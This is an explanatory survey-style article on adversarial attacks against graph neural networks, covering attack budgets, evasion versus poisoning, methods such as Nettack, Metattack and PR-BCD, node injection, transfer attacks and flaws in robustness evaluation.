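# Realistic evaluation of adversarial attacks on graph neural networks

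## Graph neural networks, attacks on them, and what an evaluation measures

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data made up of items and the links between them, such as papers and citations, accounts and friendships, or hosts and network connections. The items are called nodes and the links are called edges. A GNN computes its prediction for a node from the node's data, called its features, and the features of the nodes around it. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) surveys uses including recommendation, drug discovery, traffic forecasting, fraud detection and network intrusion detection.

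A graph neural network's prediction for a node depends partly on the node's neighbours, so an attacker who cannot alter the node itself may still change its prediction by altering what surrounds it. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) describe *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* as the first study of such attacks on graphs with node features. As examples of attackers, they point to spammers who plant false information in social networks and fraudsters who manipulate online reviews. They also note that a prediction based on many nodes might be harder to change than one based on a single node.

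### Classifying papers by their citations

Much of the research uses citation networks, in which each node is a paper and each edge is a citation. Each paper has a label, which is its topic, and features that record its words. In Cora, a small citation network used throughout this literature, the features are a vector of 1,433 entries, one for each word in a fixed vocabulary (a "bag of words"). The model is given the labels of a few papers and has to predict the others. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained on only 20 labelled papers per topic.

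Their model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is still a common victim model, the term for the model whose predictions the attacker wants to change. Each of its layers replaces a node's features with a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' features, and then applies trained weights. With two layers the whole model is

Z = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â · X · W₀ ) · W₁ )

X holds the features, one row per paper. Training sets the weights W₀ and W₁. ReLU turns negative values into zero, and softmax turns the final scores into a probability for each topic. Â encodes the graph. Its entry for two linked nodes u and v is 1/√(d_u·d_v), where d is a node's number of links plus one, since the GCN also links every node to itself. The entry for unlinked nodes is zero. Each of the two layers mixes information between linked nodes, so a paper's prediction depends only on papers up to two citations away.

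The mixing greatly improves accuracy. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports an accuracy of 55.9% for a two-layer network that ignored the links and 79.8% for a two-layer GCN. The gain depends on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to have similar features or labels. For example, papers mostly cite papers on their own topic. An attacker exploits this dependence by giving nodes misleading neighbours.

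### A flipped prediction, worked by hand

In a simplified example with two topics, each paper has a single score that already includes the trained weights. The model takes a plain mean of the scores of the target and its neighbours instead of the GCN's weighted sum. It predicts the target's topic correctly if the mean is positive.

The target scores 0.6 and its two neighbours score 0.4 and 0.2. The mean is 1.2/3 = 0.4, and the prediction is correct. An attacker adds a fake paper with a score of −1 and links it to the target. The mean drops to 0.2/4 = 0.05, which is still positive. A second fake paper at −1 brings it to −0.8/5 = −0.16, and the prediction flips.

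A single fake paper with a score of −3 would also have flipped the prediction, since (1.2 − 3)/4 = −0.45. The number of fake papers needed therefore depends on how extreme the rules allow each score to be, and also on the target. If the target had 20 neighbours and the mean were still 0.4, the scores of the target and its neighbours would sum to 21 × 0.4 = 8.4, and the attacker would need nine fake papers at −1 instead of two. In general, if n nodes (including the target) have mean m, then k injected nodes at −c flip the prediction once k·c exceeds n·m.

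The outcome is the same with the GCN's actual weights, though the numbers differ. If the two original neighbours and the fake papers link only to the target, the GCN's weighted sum for the target is about 0.44 before the attack, 0.009 after one fake paper at −1, and −0.32 after two. The first fake paper comes much closer to succeeding than it did under the plain mean. The weight 1/√(d_u·d_v) is larger for a neighbour with few links, so a newly created node with a single edge has relatively more influence on the target.

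A paper that proposes an attack therefore has to specify which feature values the attack permits. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) keeps every entry of an injected vector between the smallest and largest entries found anywhere in the original features. This excludes an entry of −3, for example, in a graph where no original entry is below −1. The rule is still loose because it checks each entry separately, so a vector with every entry at the maximum passes even if no paper in the graph has similar features.

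### The attack objective and its budget

Write the clean graph as G = (A, X), where A records the links and X the features, and the attacked graph as G′ = (A′, X′). Zügner and colleagues posed an attack on a target node v as the search for the G′ that solves

maximise  max over c ≠ c_old of [ ln Z(v, c) − ln Z(v, c_old) ]

subject to  (feature entries changed) + (edges changed) ≤ Δ

Z(v, c) is the probability the model gives to class c for node v, and c_old is the class before the attack. The bracket turns positive when some other class becomes more probable than c_old. The budget Δ limits what the attacker may change. Even a modest budget allows an enormous number of possible graphs, so attacks search them approximately.

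This version of the budget counts a changed word the same as a changed citation. Other papers limit each kind of change separately. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) sets separate limits on the number of new nodes (set to one), the edges of each new node, its non-zero feature entries, and the queries to the victim model. *GANI* (2022) derives its limits from the graph. Each injected node gets as many non-zero features as the average real node and as many links as a randomly drawn real node, up to twice the average number of links.

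Budgets also differ in scale. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) allows between one and five changes per target, whatever the target. In its most prominent experiments, *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) ties the budget for a single target to its degree, the number of links it has. In the worked example, if each fake neighbour counts as one edge, a fixed budget of five flips the target with two neighbours but not the one with 20, while a budget equal to the degree flips both. Neither convention is wrong, but a success rate obtained under one is a poor guide to the success rate under the other.

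A targeted attack tries to change the predictions for chosen nodes, one at a time. A global attack uses a single budget of changes to lower accuracy over the whole test set. When the model is already trained, Mujkanovic and colleagues allow a global attack a budget of up to 5% of the graph's edges. On a graph of 8,000 edges, that is up to 400 changes, far more than an attack on a single node would be allowed.

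Zügner and colleagues also distinguished the target from the nodes the attacker controls. In a direct attack, the attacker manipulates the target itself, while in an influencer attack, the attacker controls only other nodes. For example, a fraudster might hijack a few accounts to change how the model classifies another account they can't access. Influencer attacks fit many real situations better, but *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), a review, reports that they did less damage for the same budget in the original experiments.

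### Changing a graph or adding to it

A modification attack changes existing edges or features. An injection attack adds new nodes and links them to existing ones, as in the worked example. Chen and colleagues consider injection more practical because changing the original graph often requires too many resources. For example, an account holder can open another account more easily than edit someone else's.

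They also proved that injection can do at least as much harm as modification. The proof assumes a simplified GNN without its non-linear steps, a graph without isolated nodes, and attackers who play optimally. If a modification attack would add an edge between a target u and a node v, the injecting attacker can instead create a new node w, link it to both, and give it features that have the same effect on u. With one layer, a scaled-down copy of v's features is enough. The attacker can then adjust w's features to do more damage, which isn't possible with an added edge.

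However, the comparison depends on how changes are counted. In the theorem, one injected node counts the same as one modified edge, but the injected node in this construction comes with two edges and a complete feature vector. If those also counted toward the attacker's budget, node injection would compare less favourably with edge modification.

### Before or after training

An evasion attack changes the graph after training, when the victim's weights are fixed. A poisoning attack changes the graph before the victim trains on it. In the objective above, evasion computes Z with weights learned from G, and poisoning with weights learned from G′. Poisoning is therefore a bilevel optimization problem, because each candidate change requires retraining the victim, which produces different weights.

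Mujkanovic and colleagues call evasion the easier setting for the attacker for this reason. But an attack that is easier to compute is not necessarily more damaging. Ngo and colleagues reran Nettack, an attack that Zügner and colleagues introduced, against four undefended models on three citation graphs. With a budget of one change, the evasion version caused the victim model to misclassify 27.76% of targets, and the poisoning version 32.48%.

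Researchers disagree about whether evasion or poisoning attacks are realistic, depending on how the victim model learns. In transductive learning, the usual set-up for node classification, the model has the whole graph during training, including the test nodes but not their labels. Zügner and colleagues concluded that evasion attacks are unrealistic here because the test data are used in training, so changing them also changes the training data. In inductive learning, the model trains on one part of the graph and receives the test nodes later. Chen and colleagues prefer this set-up combined with evasion, and give the example of an academic network to which new papers are added every day. They distrust poisoning tests because a defender who never sees clean data cannot tell how corrupt the graph is. They illustrated this by training a GCN on Cora with random labels, and its training accuracy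 still came close to 100%.

In practice, a service that retrains on accumulated data is exposed to poisoning, and one that applies a fixed model to new data is exposed to evasion. Evasion in a transductive test makes little sense, and *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) shows why. The defender has seen the clean graph, including every test node, before the attack. A model can therefore store its predictions for the clean graph and return them whatever the attacker does. This leaves its clean accuracy unchanged and gives it the same accuracy under attack, so it appears perfectly robust without having learned anything about resisting attacks.

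According to *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025), many GNNs proposed as robust exploit this flaw, and *EvA* (2025) also warns of a false sense of robustness. Transductive evaluation persists partly because inductive evaluation is hard. The first paper studies conformal prediction, a method that attaches guarantees to predictions, and it keeps the transductive set-up because an inductive evasion attack also reaches the nodes used to calibrate the guarantee. Ngo and colleagues' benchmark is transductive too, so the objection applies to their evasion results for defended models.

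### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the victim model, including its trained weights. A grey-box attacker knows the data but not the model, and trains a surrogate model to stand in for it. A black-box attacker knows less, often only the victim model's outputs for the attacker's queries.

Authors define these terms differently. Ngo and colleagues call an attacker grey-box if it has the training data and labels but no access to the model. Chen and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker that has the graph and the training labels, again with no access to the model. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) assumes much the same knowledge, giving the attacker the structure, features and true labels but neither the architecture nor the parameters of the victim model. In *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection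 Attacks*, "black-box" means that the attacker learns about the victim only through a limited number of queries. Two success rates reported under the same label may therefore describe attackers with very different resources, so a reader has to check what each attacker had access to.

Real attackers rarely have white-box access, but Mujkanovic and colleagues assume it because they want to know how badly a model can fail. Robustness measured by attack is always an upper bound, and a weak attack gives a loose one. If an attack misleads a model on 30% of targets, the model withstands at most 70% of such attempts, and a better attack might lower that figure. A white-box test assesses the model's worst case, while a test with a realistic attacker measures the danger it faces from a particular opponent.

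### The standard datasets

The experiments repeatedly use four citation networks. The sizes of the first three below come from Kipf and Welling, and the size of OGB-arXiv comes from Ngo and colleagues. Links per paper is twice the number of links divided by the number of papers.

| Dataset | Papers | Citation links | Links per paper | Feature entries | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 4.0 | 1,433 | 7 |
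| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 2.8 | 3,703 | 6 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 4.5 | 500 | 3 |
| OGB-arXiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 13.8 | 128 | 40 |

The counts vary between studies, and results on CiteSeer do not always refer to the same graph. Ngo and colleagues list 3,668 links for it. Zügner and colleagues kept only the largest connected part of each graph, which left 2,110 papers in CiteSeer.

Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed are small citation graphs made from text. In *Open Graph Benchmark*, Hu, Fey and colleagues (2020) found them unsuitable as benchmarks. They cite the graphs' size and a study which found that 42% of Cora's nodes and 62% of CiteSeer's leaked information between features and labels, and that 5% of CiteSeer's nodes were duplicates. Their own collection includes OGB-arXiv, which they still class as small; they say industrial graphs have more than 100 million nodes. The older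 graphs also have few links per paper, which matters for attacks because the worked example needed two fake papers against a sparsely connected target and nine against a well-connected one.

OGB-arXiv is also made from text. *A Probabilistic Model for Node Classification in Directed Graphs* (2025) describes the dataset as supplying each paper's title and abstract, along with a vector of 128 numbers that is the average of the vectors for the individual words. Experiments usually start from these vectors rather than from the words, which are what a real author starts from.

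### What a realistic evaluation has to answer

The usual measure of an attack's success is the misclassification rate, which is the share of targeted nodes, correctly classified before the attack, that the victim model misclassifies after it. The meaning of this rate depends on the experimental set-up.

In a citation network, the attacker might be an author who wants a paper classified under another topic. This author can write new papers that cite the target but cannot delete a reference from a stranger's article, although a modification attack may include such deletions. Whether the new citations affect the target's prediction depends on how the model treats links. Kipf and Welling treat citations as undirected links, so a paper's prediction changes when another paper cites it. If a model passed information only from cited papers to the papers citing them, new citations would not affect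 the target's prediction.

What the attacker can do depends on its budget, its knowledge and the content it is permitted to use. These interact, as in the earlier trade-off between two fake papers at −1 and one at −3. If the victim model takes text as input, the permitted content should be limited to text that somebody could write.

The change also has to go unnoticed. Zügner and colleagues argued from the start that a budget alone does not make an altered graph look plausible. Chen and colleagues mention attacks that make medical papers cite many linguistics papers. Such an attack may stay within its budget and still be caught by any curator or simple filter that checks which papers cite each other.

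Finally, Ngo and colleagues ask evaluators to tune the victim model as a practitioner would, repeat the test over several random divisions of the data, choose targets of varied structure (predictions for well-connected nodes are harder to change), and include both defended and undefended models. Their own benchmark uses 50 targets per run, with three runs on each of five divisions of the data. When the victim is defended, it also matters whether the attacker knew about the defence when planning the attack.

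## How attacks choose edges and nodes

Cora has 2,708 papers, so an attacker could link or unlink any of about 3.7 million pairs. There are more than 10³⁰ ways to choose five changes. No attack can try them all, so each method needs a way to estimate quickly how much damage a change would do.

Most of the methods in current use are several years old. Ngo and colleagues ran six published attacks in their 2026 benchmark. Five (FGA, Nettack, PGD, SGA and PR-BCD) date from 2018 to 2021, and the sixth, GOttack, is from 2025.

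### FGA: following a gradient

Training a GCN uses the gradient of a loss to determine which direction to move each weight. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the links. *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) bases the Fast Gradient Attack (FGA) on this idea.

FGA starts from a GCN trained on the clean graph and a target whose label the attacker knows. It computes the target's cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. It then takes the gradient of this loss with respect to every entry of the adjacency matrix A, and averages the entries for (i, j) and (j, i) because links have no direction. A positive value means adding the link would raise the loss, and a negative value means removing it would. FGA ignores impossible changes, such as adding a link that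 already exists, and adds or removes the link with the largest absolute value among the rest. It recomputes the gradient on the altered graph before choosing the next link.

Each change requires only one gradient calculation, but the gradient has an entry for every pair of nodes, so memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes.

A more basic problem is that a gradient measures the effect of a small change, but a link can only be added or deleted whole. In the earlier worked example, the target and its two neighbours have a mean score of 0.4. Adding a neighbour with a score of −1 and a link of weight w changes the mean to (1.2 − w)/(3 + w). The slope at w = 0 is about −0.47, so extrapolating to a full link gives a mean of −0.07, which would flip the prediction. The actual mean is 0.05, so the prediction stays the same. For this target, the slope overstates the effect of an addition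 by a third and understates that of a deletion by a third, so FGA may add a link when deleting one would have done more damage.

### Nettack: exact scores on a simpler model

Zügner and colleagues avoided this error by calculating the effect of each edge change exactly, but on a simplified model. Nettack needs the graph, the features and the known labels, and uses them to train a surrogate model, a two-layer GCN without the ReLU step. Its two weight matrices then merge into one:

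Z′ = softmax( Â² · X · W )

The softmax shifts the log-probabilities of all classes by the same amount, so Nettack drops it and scores a graph by the target's margin:

L(A, X) = max over c ≠ c_old of [Â²XW](v, c) − [Â²XW](v, c_old)

In each round, Nettack lists the edges and feature entries that its rules allow it to flip, computes L for each possible flip, and makes the best one. It stops when it has used up its budget. The search is greedy, so it never undoes a change and can miss pairs of changes that only work together.

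Nettack is fast because an edge change leaves XW as it was. Only the target's row of Â² matters, and this row is zero for nodes more than two links away. Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry of the row in constant time. Features are easier still, since the surrogate is linear in them. The effect on the margin of adding word i to paper u, for a given wrong class c, is exactly

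[Â²](v, u) · ( W(i, c) − W(i, c_old) )

The best word to add is one that the model associates much more strongly with the wrong topic than with the right one, placed in a paper that strongly influences the target. The total running time grows with Δ · a · (N · t + D), where a is the number of nodes the attacker controls (one in a direct attack), N is the total number of nodes, t is the size of the target's two-link neighbourhood and D is the number of feature entries.

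The scores are exact only for the surrogate, whose weights stay fixed during the search. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) obtained slightly stronger attacks than Nettack's by computing gradients on the victim itself, and they attribute the difference to Nettack's linear surrogate.

Two later attacks reduce the number of candidates. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* introduced SGA, which uses a linear surrogate that is identical to Nettack's when it has two layers, but searches only a small subgraph around the target. This saves memory but rules out useful edges elsewhere, which Geisler and colleagues suspect is why their own attack did better. SGA also saves less memory as the surrogate gets deeper. On a graph of 2.4 million products, they found that SGA typically needed more than 32 GB with a four-layer surrogate.

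Ngo and colleagues describe GOttack as an attack that targets groups of nodes in equivalent positions in the graph and exploits the influence of these groups in gradient-based attacks. For example, all the outer nodes of a star-shaped graph form one such group. GOttack's four authors also co-wrote the benchmark, so GOttack's results on it are not an independent test.

The benchmark also includes a naive baseline attack, L¹D-RND, which uses degree and features to choose which nodes to connect, without gradients or a surrogate model. With one change per target on Cora, it misled a GCN on 13% of targets, compared with 30% for Nettack. Without such a baseline, readers can't tell how much of an attack's success rate comes from its search.

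### Metattack: gradients through training

Nettack holds the model's weights fixed, which is an approximation when the victim will retrain on the altered graph. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, accounted for retraining directly with a global poisoning attack, now usually called Metattack.

Suppose the surrogate trains for T steps, each of which moves its weights θ a little way down the gradient of the training loss. Every step uses the graph, so the final weights θ_T depend on A. The chain rule then splits the effect of a link on the attacker's loss L into two terms:

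dL/dA = ∂L/∂A + (∂L/∂θ_T) · (dθ_T/dA)

The first term is the direct effect of the link with the weights held fixed, and it is the only term FGA uses. The second is the effect of the link on what the model learns. To compute it, Metattack stores the weights from every training step and backpropagates through those steps.

The attacker wants errors on the unlabelled nodes but does not know their true labels. Metattack therefore trains the surrogate on the clean graph and treats its predictions as the labels. To choose each change, it resets the weights to random values, trains for 100 steps and computes the gradient above. It scores each node pair by multiplying the pair's gradient entry by (1 − 2a), where a is 1 for an existing edge and 0 otherwise. This reverses the sign for existing edges, so a high score always marks a damaging flip. Metattack then flips the highest-scoring pair that its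 constraints allow.

The attack is much more effective with the second term. Zügner and Günnemann changed 5% of the edges in Cora-ML, a variant of Cora, and measured a GCN's error rate on the unlabelled papers. The error rate was 16.6% on the clean graph, 17.2% after an attack that used only the first term, and 24.5% after the full attack.

In another test, they used Metattack to change 25% of the edges, trained one set of weights on the clean graph and another on the poisoned graph, and tested each set on both graphs. With the weights learned from the clean graph, accuracy fell only from 85% to 83% when they swapped in the poisoned graph. With the weights learned from the poisoned graph, accuracy was only 52% even on the clean graph. Most of the damage was therefore in the learned weights, and Metattack's changes would have made a poor evasion attack, although they were very effective as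 a poisoning attack.

About four in five of the attack's changes added an edge, mostly between papers on different topics. This pattern alone does not explain the damage. A method called DICE makes the same kind of changes at random, adding edges between classes and deleting them within classes, and it raised the error rate only to 18.0% even with access to every true label.

Each change takes time proportional to T · N², and memory must hold N² gradient entries as well as the stored weights. Zügner and Günnemann put the limit on an ordinary graphics card at roughly 20,000 nodes, about the size of PubMed. They also proposed approximations that do not store the weights, but these still need a gradient entry for every pair of nodes.

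### PGD and PR-BCD: fractional links

Greedy methods make one change at a time. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) instead optimizes all possible changes together, using projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack needs the victim model's trained weights. It gives each pair of nodes a probability of having its link flipped, then runs the model on the resulting graph, where links can be fractional.

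Each round has two steps. The first moves all the probabilities in the direction that does the most damage. If their sum then exceeds the budget, the second step, called the projection, subtracts the same amount μ from every probability, then sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. μ is chosen so that the final values sum to the budget. For example, if three node pairs have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 and the budget is one change, then μ = 0.2 and the new values are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

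After the optimization, the attack samples several graphs from these probabilities and keeps the most damaging one within the budget. Unlike a greedy search, it can drop a node pair that looked good early on. But it optimizes over a graph with fractional links, so the sampled graph may do less damage than the optimized one.

PGD still needs a number for every pair of nodes. Geisler and colleagues calculate that a full adjacency matrix takes 1.56 GB for PubMed and 115 GB for OGB-arXiv, and an attack needs several times as much memory, about 20 GB on PubMed.

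Projected Randomized Block Coordinate Descent (PR-BCD) holds only a random block of node pairs in memory. It applies the same gradient step and projection to the block, keeps the pairs whose probability is above zero, and replaces the rest with new random pairs. If more than half the pairs are above zero, it also drops those with the lowest probabilities, so that at least half the block is new each round. After a set number of rounds, it stops drawing new pairs and refines the ones it has. Memory use depends on the size of the block instead of the square of the number of nodes.

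The block can be a tiny part of the search space. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* used blocks of 3 million node pairs on OGB-arXiv, which has about 14 billion. Even if no pair had been repeated across its 400 search rounds, PR-BCD would have covered only about 8% of them. The method can still work because an attack needs only enough good edges, not the best ones. Geisler and colleagues found PR-BCD about as strong as PGD on small graphs. On larger graphs the block size mattered more, though extra rounds could partly compensate for a small block.

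GR-BCD, a greedy version of PR-BCD, flips the node pairs with the largest gradients in each block. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) also applies PR-BCD to poisoning, following Meta-PGD, an earlier attack that used PGD for poisoning. All of these attacks need a victim model that gradients can pass through.

### Why cross-entropy wastes the budget

The attacker has to choose a loss whatever the search method. Accuracy is unsuitable because it stays constant until a prediction flips, so it provides no useful gradient. Cross-entropy is the usual substitute in training, and it often works well for an attack on a single node. A global attack is different because all the nodes share one budget.

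An attack that maximises average cross-entropy can raise the loss without lowering accuracy. In a two-class problem, lowering a node's correct-class probability from 0.55 to 0.45 flips the prediction but raises the node's cross-entropy by only 0.2. Lowering the probability of an already misclassified node from 0.05 to 0.005 raises its cross-entropy by 2.3 and leaves accuracy unchanged, so the attack will favour this change. Geisler and colleagues observed this on PubMed, where the attack used much of its budget on nodes that the model already misclassified. In some runs the loss rose steadily while accuracy recovered almost to its original level.

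The alternatives use the margin m = z_true − max z_other, where z denotes the scores before the softmax. The margin is positive when the prediction is correct. The Carlini-Wagner loss, named after an attack on image classifiers, is min(−m, 0). It stops increasing once a node is misclassified, but gives all correctly classified nodes equal weight, so an attack may use all its allowed changes on confident nodes without flipping any. Masked cross-entropy is cross-entropy averaged over only the correctly classified nodes. The tanh margin is tanh(−m), which levels off for large positive and negative margins.

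The table gives the slope of each loss, calculated from these formulas, for a single node with two classes. A larger number means the attack gains more by targeting that node.

| Loss | Wrong by 3 | Wrong by 0.5 | Right by 0.5 | Right by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Tanh margin | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

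Masked cross-entropy seems ideal, and it was for greedy attacks. In one of Geisler and colleagues' tests, a greedy gradient attack changed 10% of the edges in Cora-ML. It reduced a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 73.6% with cross-entropy and to 64.1% with the masked version, with the rest of the attack unchanged.

Masking, however, hardly helped PGD. Once a node flips, its gradient is zero, so the next step adds no weight to the edges that flipped it, while the projection still subtracts μ from them. After a few rounds, these edges are too weak to keep the node misclassified, so it returns to its correct class and the process repeats. The tanh margin prevents this because its gradient stays large just after a node flips and falls close to zero only once the node is safely misclassified. The attack then uses its budget on other nodes.

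At larger budgets, Geisler and colleagues sometimes did better with a loss that targets confident nodes first than with the tanh margin. This may be because confident nodes are the hardest to flip, and a larger budget allows enough changes to flip them.

### Injecting nodes

An injection attack leaves the original links and features alone and enlarges both matrices. With n original nodes and k new ones,

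A′ = [ A  B ; Bᵀ  O ]  and  X′ = [ X ; X_new ]

where the semicolon starts a new row of blocks. B records the links between original and new nodes, O the links among the new nodes, and X_new their features. The attacker fills in B, O and X_new. Chen, Yang and colleagues set the usual limits: at most Δ new nodes, between 1 and b links for each, and every feature entry within the range found in the original data.

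An attacker who adds five new papers to Cora can choose from 13,540 possible links to existing papers and 10 among the new papers, and can set 7,165 feature entries. The type of feature largely determines how the attack can search these entries.

AFGSM, which Wang and colleagues published in 2020, is suited to binary features, such as a record of which words a paper contains. Like Nettack, it linearises the model, but it derives an approximate formula for the new node's links and features instead of testing flips one by one. This is possible because each word contributes separately in a linear model, as Nettack's expression for the effect of a word shows. For a given wrong topic c, the attacker can therefore rank the words by W(i, c) − W(i, c_old) and switch on as many of the top ones as the limit allows.

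The KDD Cup 2020, a data-mining competition that included a contest in attacking and defending graph models, used continuous features. An attacker can therefore improve a feature vector by small gradient steps and clip any entry that leaves the permitted range. But a link is either present or absent, so the attacker needs a separate method to choose links.

TDGIA, which Zou and colleagues published in 2021, first looks for original nodes whose position in the graph makes them vulnerable, and links the new nodes to those. It then optimises the new nodes' features with a smoothed loss. Chen and colleagues still considered it state of the art in 2022.

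### Replacing an added edge with a new node

Chen and colleagues' theorem comparing injection with modification measures an attack's threat by the best result it can reach within its budget. For any modification budget, injection can do at least as well with an equal or smaller budget. Besides the linearised model, optimal attackers and absence of isolated nodes mentioned earlier, the theorem assumes that the weights are fixed before the attack and that both budgets are small compared with the graph.

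For a one-layer GCN, a short calculation gives the features that the injected node w needs in order to replace an added edge between a target u and a node v. With the edge, v contributes x_v/√(d_u·d_v) to u, where x_v is v's feature vector and d is a node's number of links plus one, counted after the addition. The injected node has two links, one to u and one to v, so d_w = 3 and it contributes x_w/√(3·d_u). The value of d_u is the same in both cases, because u gains one link either way. The two contributions are equal if

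x_w = x_v · √(3/d_v)

If v originally had four links, then d_v = 6 and w receives v's features multiplied by about 0.71. Because the graph is assumed to have no isolated nodes, v started with at least one link, so d_v is at least 3 and the factor never exceeds one. The copy therefore stays within the permitted range as long as that range includes zero.

This only matches the modification. Any extra damage comes from the gradient steps with which the attacker then improves x_w.

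The construction needs continuous features, since binary features cannot take a value like 0.71. It also covers only added edges. Chen and colleagues focus on these because earlier work found them the most harmful type of modification, which is consistent with Metattack's tendency to add edges. The theorem compares the best possible attacks, but every method described above is an approximation, so a good modification attack may still beat a mediocre injection attack on the same graph.

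Finally, the theorem assumes that the victim has no defence. Chen and colleagues show that the new node becomes less similar to its target as the attacker optimises x_w, and a defence can look for this dissimilarity.

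## Attacking a model the attacker cannot inspect

Most of the searches described so far need a model whose weights or gradients the attacker can read. If the victim runs on someone else's server, the attacker has two options. A transfer attack computes changes to the graph on a surrogate model, then uses the altered graph against the victim. A query attack submits altered graphs to the victim and uses its predictions to choose the next changes.

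In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a surrogate model on the graph, its features and some labels, runs a method such as Nettack or Metattack on it, and makes the resulting changes in the real graph. The attacker needs labels but does not have to query the victim model. Labels are easy to get for a citation graph, where anyone can look up a paper's topic, but a fraudster rarely has a platform's list of confirmed fraud cases. An attacker without labels could ask the victim model to classify unaltered nodes and train the surrogate on its predictions.

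A query attack can work without a surrogate, but how much the attacker learns from each query depends on what the victim model returns. In the earlier worked example, adding one fake paper at −1 lowered the target's mean from 0.4 to 0.05 but left the prediction unchanged. An attacker who sees the model's scores learns that this change almost worked, while one who sees only the predicted class, called a hard label, can't distinguish it from a useless change.

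Researchers have compared different levels of access to the model since the first attacks on graph neural networks. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (2018) introduced RL-S2V, which uses reinforcement learning to choose which edges to change, and tested it with different amounts of information about the target model.

### Why a similar surrogate flatters an attack

Researchers often train the surrogate and the victim on the same graph, with the same labelled nodes and nearly the same architecture. For example, Nettack's surrogate is a simplified GCN, and the victim is usually a GCN. Such models have similar gradients and make similar mistakes, so the attack does almost as well as if the attacker had access to the victim.

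In the worked example, suppose the surrogate uses the GCN's weights and the victim takes a plain mean. The attacker links one fake paper to the target and looks for the mildest score that flips the surrogate's prediction. A score of −1.1 is enough because it brings the GCN's weighted sum to about −0.03. But the victim's mean is (1.2 − 1.1)/4 = 0.025, so its prediction stays correct. An evaluator who tested the attack on another GCN would have recorded a success. The attacker could compensate with a more extreme score, such as −1.5, but that makes the fake paper more conspicuous.

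When surrogate-based attacks serve as baselines for a new method, they are sometimes given a surrogate with the same architecture as the victim. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this for each rival attack in *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective*. An attacker who could not identify the victim's architecture would probably do worse with these attacks.

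The victim may differ from the surrogate in its architecture, in how it turns text into features, or in having a defence that the surrogate lacks. PR-BCD is less effective on victims unlike its surrogate.

### Transfer between eight architectures

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, measured how well attacks transfer between architectures. Their study, known as GraphRE after its code, defines an adversarial transferability rate:

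ATR = (Acc_transfer − Acc_specific) / Acc_specific

Acc_transfer is the target model's accuracy after an attack computed on another model, and Acc_specific is its accuracy after an attack computed on the target model itself. If these are 72% and 60%, the ATR is 0.2. A lower ATR means the attack transfers better. At zero, the transferred attack does as much damage as the specific one, and below zero it does more.

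Wu and colleagues tested eight models from five families:

- GCN, ChebNet and SGC, which are convolutional models (SGC is a linear GCN, like Nettack's surrogate)
- GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour
- APPNP and AirGNN, which spread information over several steps while preserving some of each node's own signal
- GraphSAGE, which samples neighbours
- GIN, which aims to distinguish graphs with different structures

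The graphs were Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed and Amazon Photo, a network of 7,650 products with links between those that customers buy together. All the attacks were poisoning attacks, so each victim model was retrained on the altered graph. The results are averages over ten runs. The transfer tests between architectures used Metattack with a budget of 5% of the edges.

Attacks computed on GAT transferred best, and those computed on the other models generally transferred poorly. This counts against the common choice of a GCN as surrogate. Attacks from other models easily misled GCN, while GAT and APPNP were the most resistant targets. Wu and colleagues plot the rates without tabulating them, so the direction of these differences is clearer than their size.

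The rate is also flawed because it leaves out the target's clean accuracy. On Cora, GCN's accuracy was 73.5% on the clean graph and 69.7% after Metattack changed 5% of the edges. If the second figure is Acc_specific, a transferred attack that did nothing would have an ATR of 0.055. For GAT, which fell from 75.5% to 70.0%, the same attack would have an ATR of 0.078. GAT would look like the harder target even though the attack affected neither model. Dividing the accuracy lost to the transferred attack by the accuracy lost to the specific one would avoid this problem.

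Clean accuracy also affects the study's conclusions about which architectures are robust. Wu and colleagues measure robustness by accuracy after an attack. They recommend APPNP and AirGNN, and call GraphSAGE and GIN highly vulnerable. The table gives their results for Metattack on Cora with 10% of the edges changed; the last column is the difference between the other two.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy after attack (%) | Points lost |
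|---|---|---|---|
| AirGNN | 76.55 | 67.64 | 8.91 |
| APPNP | 76.23 | 65.99 | 10.24 |
| GAT | 75.51 | 64.71 | 10.80 |
| GCN | 73.52 | 64.55 | 8.97 |
| SGC | 72.30 | 60.19 | 12.11 |
| GIN | 70.21 | 60.52 | 9.69 |
| GraphSAGE | 66.21 | 60.29 | 5.92 |
| ChebNet | 59.25 | 52.67 | 6.58 |

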